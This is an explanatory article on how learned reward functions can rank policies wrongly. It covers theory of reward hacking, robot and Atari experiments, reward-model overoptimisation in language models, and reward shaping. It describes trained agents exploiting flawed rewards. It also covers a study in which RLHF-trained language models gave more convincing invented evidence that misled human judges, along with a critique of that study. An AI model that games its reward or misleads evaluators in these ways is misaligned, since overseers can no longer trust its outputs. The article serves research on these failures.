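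The angle also determines which policy training ends at. If the learned reward gives hits more than twice the weight of survival, it is within about 27 degrees of the true reward, and its optimum is policy A, so training loses no true reward. Between about 27 and 37 degrees the optimum is B, and beyond that it is C. A slight change in the learned reward can therefore move the optimum from 10 hits to 6, or from 6 to none, if it crosses one of these thresholds, while a change of the same size that crosses neither leaves the optimum where it was.

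Karwowski and colleagues also prove when one policy's lead over another under the learned reward is large enough to trust. Suppose we know only that the true reward lies within some angle θ of the learned one. We can be certain which policy is better under the true reward only if the lead, divided by the distance between the policies' occupancy measures, is at least sin θ times the length of the learned reward's direction. A small lead between two policies that behave very differently is therefore weak evidence. In the flat version of the shooting game, C leads A by 3 points over a distance of about 19, which would settle their order only if the true reward lay within 13 degrees of the learned one. The gain in learned reward per unit of distance never increases along the path of steepest ascent, so the later steps of training are the least trustworthy.

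Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the true return falls in small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. In each run they drew two rewards at random, took one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten stand-ins for it. They then trained policies on each stand-in with increasing intensity. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases.

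The 19.3% figure doesn't measure how often a learned reward misranks trained policies. The stand-ins were blends of random rewards, whereas the errors of a reward fitted to human choices come from the data and the model. The figure also counts only drops in the true return, which excludes some reversals. The true return can rise throughout training on a stand-in and still end below what training on the true reward would have reached.

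### Does a reversed pair always exist?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues ask whether a learned reward could be wrong in some respects and still safe to optimise by any route. They call two rewards hackable if, among the policies under consideration, there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two rewards are hackable exactly when they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. If there is no such pair, raising the return under one reward never lowers the return under the other.

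This kind of safety is almost impossible when the policies include every stochastic policy, meaning every way of assigning probabilities to actions in each state. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions.

If two rewards point in different directions, some small change in behaviour raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. A policy that gives every action some probability can change slightly in any direction, so there is always a nearby policy that does better under one reward and worse under the other.

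The cleaning robot whose stand-in reward ignores the kitchen is another example. The stand-in doesn't reverse the ranking of any two fixed choices of rooms, but it can reverse the ranking when the robot acts randomly. If one policy cleans only the attic with probability 0.9 and otherwise cleans nothing, and another always cleans only the kitchen, their true returns are 0.9 and 1, but their stand-in returns are 0.9 and 0. Always cleaning only the attic would tie with the kitchen policy under the true reward, so a small chance of cleaning nothing makes the attic policy worse, yet the stand-in still ranks it higher.

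The theorem still holds if we consider only good policies, meaning all those whose return is within some fixed distance of the best, however small the distance. It also holds for policies that are nearly deterministic.

It does not hold for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment. If the set contains at least two policies that behave differently, every reward has at least one unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Skalse and colleagues find one by gradually turning the reward's direction until two policies it ranked differently are tied, and stopping before their order flips. The stand-in that ignores the kitchen is one such partner. The proof shows only that these rewards exist, and the usual way of fitting a reward to comparisons does nothing to steer it towards one.

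Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts even a single reversed pair of policies, including when the two differ negligibly or training would never reach them. It is also symmetric, so it counts excellent policies that the learned reward happens to score low. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Undervaluing such a policy doesn't matter, because training wouldn't find it. The researchers suggest ignoring small differences in true return, or weighting each reversal by how likely it is to arise in training.

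Optimising a hackable reward doesn't always reverse the ranking. If the learned reward in the shooting game instead gives 0.8 for each hit and 0.2 for each unit of survival, it is hackable because a policy with 4 hits and a survival of 13 scores 5.8, while one with 5 hits and a survival of 8 scores 5.6, although the second is better under the true reward. But steepest ascent on this learned reward from the same starting point increases the number of hits throughout and ends at policy A, the best policy under the true reward.

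## Which errors make a learned reward prefer the worse policy?

Whether training on a hackable reward produces a good policy depends on which behaviours the reward overrates. Tien and colleagues, whose experiments include the Reacher example, scored both policies under the learned and true rewards on several tasks. They then examined the learned rewards to find out which behaviours they rewarded.

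### Three robot tasks

Two of the other tasks simulate a robot arm helping a person. In Feeding, the robot carries food on a spoon to the person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on the person's arm.

For each task, Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward, and produced worse behaviour by replacing between 0% and 100% of the expert's actions with random ones. This gave 324 trajectories, and they used the true reward to label the better one in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. They fitted a neural network to these labels and tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. Finally, they trained policies on the learned reward and on the true reward, for a million steps each, and averaged the results of three runs.

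| Task and preference accuracy | Policy | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, 96.6% | Learned-reward policy | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| | True-reward policy | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding, 97.6% | Learned-reward policy | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| | True-reward policy | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Itch Scratching, 92.8% | Learned-reward policy | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
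| | True-reward policy | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

The learned reward reverses the true ranking in all three tasks, although it ordered more than nine in ten test pairs correctly.

The 52,326 comparisons contain less information than their number suggests. If the labels have no errors, the 323 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking fix the order of all 324 trajectories. The trajectories also come from a single expert acting with varying amounts of randomness, so anything that reveals how random the behaviour is will help to order them. The test trajectories came from the same source, which may be why they didn't expose the problem.

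Training the reward on more comparisons did not reliably produce a better policy. In Reacher, as the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326, preference accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.2% and then 96.6%, but the learned-reward policy's true return went from −13.3 to −11.9 and then fell to −42.7. In Feeding, the policy's true return improved from −153.0 to −45.4 and then −27.4, but remained far below the true-reward policy's 128.9. The learned reward ranked the worse policy higher at every data size in all three tasks, and also in Lunar Lander.

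In HalfCheetah, by contrast, where a two-legged simulated robot has to run, the reward learned from the largest dataset ranked the two policies correctly. The learned-reward policy had a true return of 1,237, compared with 3,447 for the true-reward policy, and the learned reward also scored it lower, at 191 compared with 816. Reinforcement learning had failed to find a policy that scored well on the learned reward. With the smallest dataset, the learned reward did prefer the worse policy. Tien and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah is easier because its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward network receives as an input.

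### What the rewards paid for

To see what each reward depended on, Tien and colleagues calculated how much its output changed when they slightly changed each input.

In Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward folds its arm and spins very fast. The learned reward correctly ranks a still, folded arm below a successful reach, but it also rises slightly with joint speed. In the training data, faster movement was associated with slightly higher true reward. This small error becomes large when the policy reaches speeds far outside the data. For example, if a reward adds 0.01 per unit of speed, a normal movement at speed 2 earns an extra 0.02 per step, while spinning at speed 100 earns an extra 1.

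In Feeding, the learned reward depends on the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should depend on the distance. Nearly all of the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where the two measures agree. Suppose d is how many centimetres the spoon is in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it:

| Spoon position | d | Reward based on distance, −\|d\| | Reward based on signed difference, −d |
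|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind | −10 | −10 | 10 |

The two rewards rank positions in front of the mouth in the same order, but a policy that maximises the signed one moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

The Itch Scratching reward contains a similar sign error. It also gives too much weight to the movements of two of the arm's joints. The resulting policy swings the last section of the arm in a circle while keeping the tip near the itch.

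### Irrelevant inputs, noisy labels and hidden state

Tien and colleagues then changed the inputs and the labels to see which errors made the policies worse.

In Reacher, some inputs to the learned reward, including the joints' angles and speeds, have no effect on the true reward. Removing these inputs greatly improved the learned-reward policy, and performance fell almost linearly as the researchers put more of them back. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in Feeding, because the main error there involves the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which does affect the true reward. Knowing exactly which inputs matter therefore does not guarantee that the learned reward will use them correctly.

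Tien and colleagues next simulated imperfect judges. One judge chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1, so it sometimes preferred the worse trajectory. Another gave slightly less weight to earlier steps, a third skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, and a fourth gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Performance fell sharply even though preference accuracy stayed high. The Bradley-Terry judge mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs in the experiments with a reported error rate. Its mistakes were mostly on pairs with similar returns, which may be the ones that best distinguish the true reward from a close imitation.

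The noisy labels made the learned reward less accurate on states outside the training data. The researchers measured this with EPIC, Gleave and colleagues' measure of the distance between reward functions, which is zero when two rewards are equivalent. In Feeding, the reward trained on noisy labels was slightly closer to the true reward on the preference data than the one trained on perfect labels, at 0.136 compared with 0.165. On the states that policies visited during reinforcement learning, it was further away, at 0.164 compared with 0.130. A larger reward network showed the same pattern when compared with a smaller one.

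In another experiment on Feeding, Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the reward network's input. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded in 4% of attempts. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of attempts, also without information about the food. A policy can feed someone without that information by moving the spoon steadily, but a reward function needs it to distinguish a full spoon from an empty one. When the reward network received information about the food, the learned-reward policy succeeded in 97% of attempts. The reward network also received information about the food in the main experiment, where the success rate was only 60%, and they do not explain the difference.

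A reward network can fail even when its inputs contain the necessary information. A scratch in Itch Scratching counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the previous contact, and does not press too hard. The reward network received the positions and forces needed to check all three conditions, but it did not learn to combine them, even with more data or a larger network. Adding a single input that indicated whether the arm had just scratched greatly improved performance.

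Another experiment penalised unfamiliar behaviour to keep the policy close to the preference data, using a second neural network to estimate how unfamiliar each step was. This made performance even worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit errors in the second network too.

### Frozen rewards and new policies

In the main robot experiments, each reward was fixed before the final policies trained on it. Many systems instead train the reward and the policy together and keep collecting labels on the policy's latest behaviour. A reward trained this way may guide that policy well without describing the task. One way to check is to freeze the reward and train a new policy on it from scratch.

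In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) learned rewards for nine games from recordings of expert play and up to 6,800 comparisons of short clips. In most experiments, the game score supplied the labels for these comparisons. They froze the reward from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent scored far lower than agents trained while the reward was still being updated. The new agent's return under the learned reward kept rising during training while its game score collapsed.

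Ibarz and colleagues did not score a true-reward policy under these frozen rewards, so one of the four numbers is missing. But their plots show a ranking reversal between two versions of the same agent. The later version gets a higher frozen reward but a lower game score than the earlier one. A failure of reinforcement learning can't explain this, because the agent got better at collecting the reward it was training on.

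Part of the problem is when the learned reward arrives. The learned rewards matched the game score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and Ibarz and colleagues attribute the exploits to imprecisely timed rewards. For example, if a reward arrives just before the agent completes a scoring move, the agent could collect it repeatedly without finishing the move. The network also had little evidence that a clip worth 100 points was much better than one worth 11, because error-free comparisons show only which clip is better.

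Christiano and colleagues found a simpler failure in Pong, a table-tennis game in which each side tries to get the ball past the other. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent in some runs learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. They concluded that the learned reward had captured only part of the true one, probably because a beginner loses almost every point, so the early clips contain many more examples of losing points than of winning them.

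A learned reward that correctly subtracts 1 for each lost point can still prefer the worse policy if it gives nothing for a point won. An agent that wins 21–5 has a true return of 16 but a learned return of −5. An agent that rallies forever without trying to win has a return of 0 under both rewards, so the learned reward ranks it higher.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied how the choice of training data affects a learned reward once it is frozen. They trained rewards and policies together in HalfCheetah, using 2,000 comparisons each time and varying how long the policy trained between rounds of data collection. With more training between rounds, the original policy improved, but new policies trained on the frozen reward got worse. Each setting included ten learned rewards and five new policies per reward.

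With more practice, the original policy soon mostly behaved well, so the comparisons contained few examples of bad or middling behaviour. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward therefore gave poor guidance to a new policy, which starts out behaving badly. If so, part of the failure may not be a ranking reversal, because the reward might rank a good policy above the new one and still not help the new policy improve, as in Tien and colleagues' HalfCheetah result. Comparing the two policies' learned returns would settle this, but McKinney and colleagues compare only their true returns.

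Their second experiment avoids this ambiguity because the researchers calculated the new policy directly from the frozen reward instead of finding it by reinforcement learning, so it came very close to maximising that reward. The environment is a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. Some of the new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The original policies had rarely visited the outer room, and the learned reward sometimes gave very high values to squares there. Averaging five separately trained reward networks lowered these mistaken values, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original.

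The effect of extra practice did not appear in a simpler 10-by-10 grid.

### Over-optimising language models

Some experiments on language models use a larger reward model in place of the true reward. The standard early study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and optimised a language model against each one. As optimisation continued, the large model's score, which they call the gold score, first rose and then fell.

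To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measure how far the optimised model has moved from the original by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They found that these formulas fit the gold score:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − β d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly further optimisation cancels it. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. Halving β doubles both the peak score and the distance at which it occurs. Larger reward models had smaller values of β. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

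Gao and colleagues use these curves to separate two kinds of error. Suppose the learned score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Responses that score 2 points above average then have a true reward that is, on average, only 1 point above average, because the other point comes from noise. But choosing responses with higher scores would still raise the true reward, so this kind of noise can't explain why the true reward falls.

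Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to changes in the kind of response. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Optimisation then produces answers much longer than any in the data, and the extra length no longer helps. In other experiments, they had seen models produce very long answers when short ones would have been preferable.

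Direct alignment algorithms have the same problem, although they train the language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall when GPT-4 independently judged which answer was better. Smaller models relied more heavily on length. Correcting for length changed the results but did not stop the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse, so length is only one of the features these models exploit.

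Training a reward model on more comparisons raises the peak gold score slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels and the gold score. For each trained reward model, they generated up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the number of responses at which best-of-N reached its highest gold score. The peak score grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(ln M) increases by only about 40%, but the fitted curves also include a constant, so the gain in gold score can grow by a different percentage.

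Aouad and colleagues derive this pattern from a simple model. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. If the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of those responses is on average at most about σ√(2 ln 2M) better than a typical one. The data can't support a larger gain, however well the reward model fits them. Their model assumes that the quality of one response can't be inferred from the quality of others. This is too pessimistic, since reward models are useful because they generalise to new responses.

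The formula nevertheless fits the experiments well, explaining 99.2% of the variation for the smallest reward model when the labels contain no noise. A formula based on ln M explains 99.0%, so that experiment hardly distinguishes the two. The results for the larger reward models favour √(ln M). The pattern also held, with a slightly worse fit, when added noise changed about a third of the labels.

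Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both take the gold score from a second reward model. Any weakness the two models share, such as overrating confident answers, would raise both scores and go unnoticed. These studies measure how far a smaller reward model departs from a larger one, which may itself differ from what people want.

### When the human judges are wrong

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared human approval of a language model's answers with their correctness. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a reward model fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses. They then gave people three minutes to judge whether each answer was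 correct.

After training, the share of answers that people approved rose by 9.4 percentage points, but the share that were correct fell by 1.8 points. That fall is small for a test of 250 questions, and Wen and colleagues conclude only that correctness did not improve. On questions that the model answered wrongly both before and after training, people accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after. The trained model gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence.

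Results were similar with a reward model made specifically for this task, where approval rose by 6.0 points, and in programming, where it rose by 14.3 points. The programming reward checked only whether a program passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because human judges tended to write just a few simple tests. After training, incorrect programs often passed the judges' tests too, and the judges accepted 47.9% of incorrect programs, up from 29.6%.

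Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models gave more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. Approval therefore ranked the model trained on the flawed reward above the more accurate one. In the question-answering task, this may be partly because correctness training rewarded only the final choice. The model's arguments stayed unconvincing, and people often said they were unsure.

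Mistakes in the code may explain much of these results. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that major bugs made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. When the critics corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but Wen and colleagues' figures are weak evidence about how often ordinary training leads models to do so.

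Labels that were mistaken or didn't match the game score also caused problems in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments, where some of the judges were people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human judge penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the judge cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop because the restart gave it an easy hit. People also mislabelled 5% to 10% of the clips by accident. Simulated mistakes at that rate had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

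### Four kinds of error

The errors behind these failures fall into four groups, and more data of the same kind would do little for most of them:

| Error | How it favours the worse policy | Example | Effect of more data from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlate | The reward pays for something that merely accompanied success | Joint speed in Reacher | Little, while the correlation lasts |
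| Poor coverage | The policy reaches situations that the data hardly include | The outer room in the grid | Little, because the gap remains |
| Label error | The judge chooses the worse behaviour | Accepting a convincing wrong answer | Averages out random mistakes but repeats systematic ones |
| Missing information | The reward can't detect something that matters | Spilled food in Feeding | None, because the input is still missing |

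One failure can involve several of these errors. Spinning in Reacher exploits a spurious correlate, which did so much harm because the data contained no very fast spins. Either labelling a few spins as bad or removing joint speed from the reward's inputs might have corrected the reward.

Label error is an unlikely cause in the Beam Rider comparison because the rankings followed the game score. The learned reward may have favoured something that correlated with good play, such as signs of long survival, or the 12 recordings may have contained too little of the behaviour that the trained policy developed. Removing suspect features from the reward would test the first explanation, and adding ranked recordings of the trained policy would test the second.

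## Can the policy trained on the learned reward really be the better one?

When a learned reward ranks the policy trained on it above the policy trained on the true reward, the ranking may be correct, because training on the true reward can fail to find better policies.

The reward in these experiments is used both to define success and to train the policy, and the best reward for one purpose may not be the best for the other. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for leaving a maze and 0 otherwise. This reward defines success exactly, but a robot that never reaches the exit learns nothing from it. The robot may learn better from a reward for getting closer to the exit, even though getting closer is not the goal.

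Even an agent trained "on the true reward" may learn from a modified version of it. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues followed the standard practice of clipping each reward to between −1 and 1. An event worth 100 points therefore gave the agent the same reward as one worth 10, although it added ten times as much to the game score.

### Cases where the learned reward did better

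Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks, using either the true reward or a reward learned from comparisons between clips of behaviour. The comparison labels were synthetic and always favoured the clip with the higher true reward. With 700 labels, agents trained on the learned reward did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. With 1,400, they did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, averaged over five runs.

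Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before a success. Each comparison covers a whole clip, so the network may spread credit for a success over the steps leading up to it. But the agents with learned rewards also received a bonus for acting more randomly, which helped them cope with a changing reward. The researchers mention this bonus only for those agents, so extra exploration may explain part of their small advantage.

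In Ant, a task in which a four-legged robot has to run, a reward learned from human labels worked much better than one learned from synthetic labels. This does not show that human labels beat the true reward, because both rewards were learned. The human judges were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright and to use speed only as a tie-breaker. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. The human labels came from a single training run, so the difference could partly be luck.

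Enduro does provide a comparison with the true reward. An agent driving at random rarely overtakes another car, so A3C, the algorithm in these experiments, learned little from the game score. Human judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels beat the one trained on the score. The result from human labels also came from a single run, while the result from the game score was an average of three.

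However, the human-trained agent did only about as well as DQN, another algorithm, trained on the game score. DQN estimates the value of each action and learns repeatedly from stored play, whereas A3C learns from its most recent play. Ibarz and colleagues give scores for several combinations of algorithm and reward in Enduro, including DQfD, a version of DQN that also learns from recordings of expert play:

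| Algorithm | Source of reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | Synthetic comparisons | 0 |
| DQN | Synthetic comparisons | 1,600 |
| DQfD | Synthetic comparisons | 1,200 |
| DQfD | Game score | 1,930 |

One algorithm learned nothing from the same kind of labels that another used to learn to play well. With DQfD, the true reward also produced a better policy than the learned reward did. The advantage of human labels in Enduro therefore depends on the algorithm.

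DQfD did better with the true reward in seven of nine games. It did better with the learned reward in Pong (19 points to 11) and Private Eye (52,000 to 42,500). Ibarz and colleagues warn that the comparison is uneven, because the labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience. This disadvantage makes the two wins more surprising. In Private Eye, Ibarz and colleagues also labelled clips of expert play as better than the agent's early attempts, which raised the score, so the learned reward may have helped there by teaching the agent to imitate an expert.

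### Shaping a reward without changing the goal

Reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide a learner, can go wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a well-known case in which a learner riding a simulated bicycle earned extra reward for moving towards its destination but lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

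F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns a bonus, and moving back costs a matching amount.

For example, suppose a robot starts three squares from a goal, the potential is minus the distance to the goal, and γ is 1. Each step forward earns a bonus of 1, and each step back brings a penalty of 1. If the robot walks straight to the goal, it earns 3. If it steps forward once, back once and then forward three times, it still earns 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If steps back had no penalty, the detour would earn 4, and the robot could increase its total without limit by going back and forth.

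The same cancellation happens in general. Over an episode of n steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has a potential of zero, or if the episode never ends and discounting shrinks the first term to nothing, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy that starts in the same state gains or loses that same amount. The best policy stays the best, and all the others keep their order too.

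Ng and colleagues also proved that no other added reward for moving between states preserves the best policies in every environment, so a designer must know something about the environment to use one safely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* extends their result to the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

Potential-based shaping helps by giving the learner a head start. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, it has the same effect as starting with different estimates of how much reward each action will bring. A good potential gives the learner good initial estimates, which it then corrects from experience. But the gain can be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports only marginal improvements in learning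 speed in tests on a humanoid robot, although the potential-based terms needed less careful scaling than ordinary shaping terms.

If a learned reward differs from the true one only by such a term, it ranks all policies correctly when they start in the same state. If the policy trained on the learned reward is better than the one trained on the true reward, both rewards will rank it higher.

Ordinary preference learning doesn't guarantee this, though. Judges who favour clips of a car closing in on the one ahead reward progress, but they may not penalise falling back by the same amount. Ibarz and colleagues found that human labels beat synthetic ones in Beam Rider, probably because the judges shaped the reward usefully. But in games that require a lot of exploration, the judges' preference for agents that explored in certain directions created "reward pits", where the agent repeated useless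 behaviour.

### When a limited agent needs a different reward

Potential-based shaping can't help an agent that is unable to find or follow the best policy however long it trains. Such an agent may need a reward with a different best policy. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, set out the search for this reward as an optimisation problem:

r* = the reward r that maximises E[ F(h) ]

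Here h is the full history of an agent that learns with reward r in a randomly chosen environment, and F(h) is the designer's measure of success, called fitness. The agent gets information about F only through r. If one of the candidate rewards is exactly the agent's fitness, then r* can't do worse than that reward, because the search could always choose it.

They illustrate this with a simulated bird that hunts for worms on a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. After the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. Fitness is the number of worms the bird eats in 10,000 steps.

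The bird builds a model of its surroundings and plans the best actions according to that model. But the model is based on the false assumption that everything relevant is visible from the current square, so it predicts food where the bird has found food before, and the bird gets stuck.

Singh and colleagues gave the bird one reward for eating and another for taking actions it had not taken recently in the same square. They then searched for the best weights:

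| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The best reward put nearly seven times as much weight on novelty as on eating, yet the bird ate hundreds of times more worms than when it was rewarded only for eating. Potential-based shaping could not have achieved this, because the bird already planned perfectly according to its model and shaping would not have changed which plan was best.

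In another experiment, an agent had to open boxes to find food. The best reward also gave the agent points for opening boxes, even though the goal was only to eat. Some other rewards went too far, making the agent open boxes even more often but spend too little time eating.

These experiments show that the best reward for training an agent can differ from the goal, but they do not show that preference learning will find that reward. Singh and colleagues tested many rewards (54,000 in the box experiment) and chose the one whose agents achieved the highest fitness. Preference learning fits a reward to comparisons without this selection step. Automated reward design does include it. For example, *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose parts of a reward and an optimiser to tune their weights by training policies in simulation.

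### Errors that speed up training

Shang and colleagues show that a reward can also help by scoring mediocre behaviour incorrectly. They study policy gradient algorithms, which most developers use to train language models by reinforcement learning. These algorithms gradually change the probability of each output to raise the average reward.

In their simplified model, each output y has an internal score, and its probability π(y) is proportional to the exponential of that score. If the outputs have nothing in common, then during training the score changes at the rate

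π(y) × [ r(y) − V ]

where r(y) is the output's reward and V is the policy's current average reward. An output gains if its reward is above average, but it gains slowly if the policy rarely produces it. A common, fairly good output can therefore grow much faster than a rare, excellent one.

Suppose three outputs have true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the values Shang and colleagues use in a simulation. The policy starts by producing the best output 1% of the time, the middling one 50% and the bad one 49%, so the average reward is −0.08. The best output's score rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.08 = 0.011, while the middling output's score rises at 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44, about 41 times as fast. The policy soon produces the middling output almost every time, which raises the average to almost 0.8. The best output is then only 0.2 above average and even rarer than before, so training nearly stalls.

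Now suppose a learned reward wrongly gives the middling output −1. Only the best output is above average, so it grows without competition. Solving the equations gives these results:

| Training time | Best output, true reward | True return, true reward | Best output, learned reward | True return, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | −0.08 | 1% | −0.08 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.74 | 1.4% | −0.08 |
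| 200 | 0.1% | 0.80 | 99.8% | 1.00 |
| 20,000 | over 99% | 1.00 | over 99% | 1.00 |

The policy takes about 40 units of training with the learned reward to produce the best output 90% of the time, compared with about 17,000 units with the true reward.

Which policy is better depends on when training stops, even though the error in the learned reward stays the same. At time 10, the learned reward gives the policy trained on it −0.97 and the policy trained on the true reward −0.99, so it ranks the worse policy higher. At time 200, the ranking is the same, but the policy trained on the learned reward is now the better one. By time 20,000, the two policies are almost equally good.

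Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. They sort errors by their effect on training:

| Error in the learned reward | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because training can end at the bad output |
| A bad output that is more common than the best one gets a middling score | Harmful, because training can stall there |
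| An output has the wrong score, but the score is below the initial average | Benign, unless it is the best output |
| A very rare output has the wrong score | Benign for a limited amount of training |
| A middling output that is more common than the best one gets a low score | Beneficial, because training avoids stalling there |

The proof that errors on rare outputs are benign requires the outputs' initial probability to be exponentially smaller for longer training. With enough optimisation, a response that starts at 1% can still take over, as it did in the earlier example with a weak penalty.

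The theory also relies on strong assumptions. It considers only one prompt, and the policy is a linear softmax, so each output's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Training follows the exact direction that raises the average reward fastest, whereas real training estimates this direction from samples. The main theorem also assumes that the outputs share no features. If the best and middling outputs are similar, training on the middling one can help the policy reach the best one, so giving the middling output a low reward may be a mistake. If their features point in opposite directions, the stall gets worse.

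The researchers tested the idea of stalling on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Each prompt came with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb, and a response counted as correct only if it met both. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, while the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was initially much easier, the model trained with partial credit sometimes learned only that one, while the one trained without it learned both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked.

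This supports the idea that middling outputs can stall training, but it is not an example of a learned reward beating the true one, because the reward that worked better, the one without partial credit, was the true reward. Shang and colleagues also found a case where partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed. They cite other work in which a model almost never produced a fully correct answer at first, and training with partial credit before switching to full credit gave better results. They also use the theory to design accuracy measures that ignore some harmless errors.

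### Telling a real improvement from a false one

If the true reward is available, the two-by-two table of returns can show whether the learned-reward policy πL really beats the true-reward policy πT. The comparison takes four steps:

1. Train each policy several times, and score all of them under both rewards on the same new episodes. A single run, like those with human labels in Ant and Enduro, can't show whether the difference is luck.
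2. Give both policies the same algorithm, amount of training and encouragement to explore. Otherwise, the difference may have nothing to do with the reward.
3. Train longer on the true reward, and try a second algorithm. Then score the new policy under both rewards, because a learned reward that was right about the earlier true-reward policy may be wrong about the later one.
4. Measure success directly, for example by counting completed tasks, and watch the behaviour.

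The last step matters because the true reward may leave out something the designer cares about. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for using large forces from their robot tasks because human judges couldn't see the forces in the clips. A policy that scored higher on the remaining reward might have used much more force, so a designer who cared about wear on a real robot would need to measure the force separately.

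The results can be read as follows:

| Higher learned return | Higher true return | After more training on the true reward | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| πL | πT | Not needed | The learned reward misranks the pair |
| πL | πL | πT catches up | πL was better, but mainly because it learned faster |
| πL | πL | πT stays behind | The learned reward helps this learner find a policy it otherwise misses |
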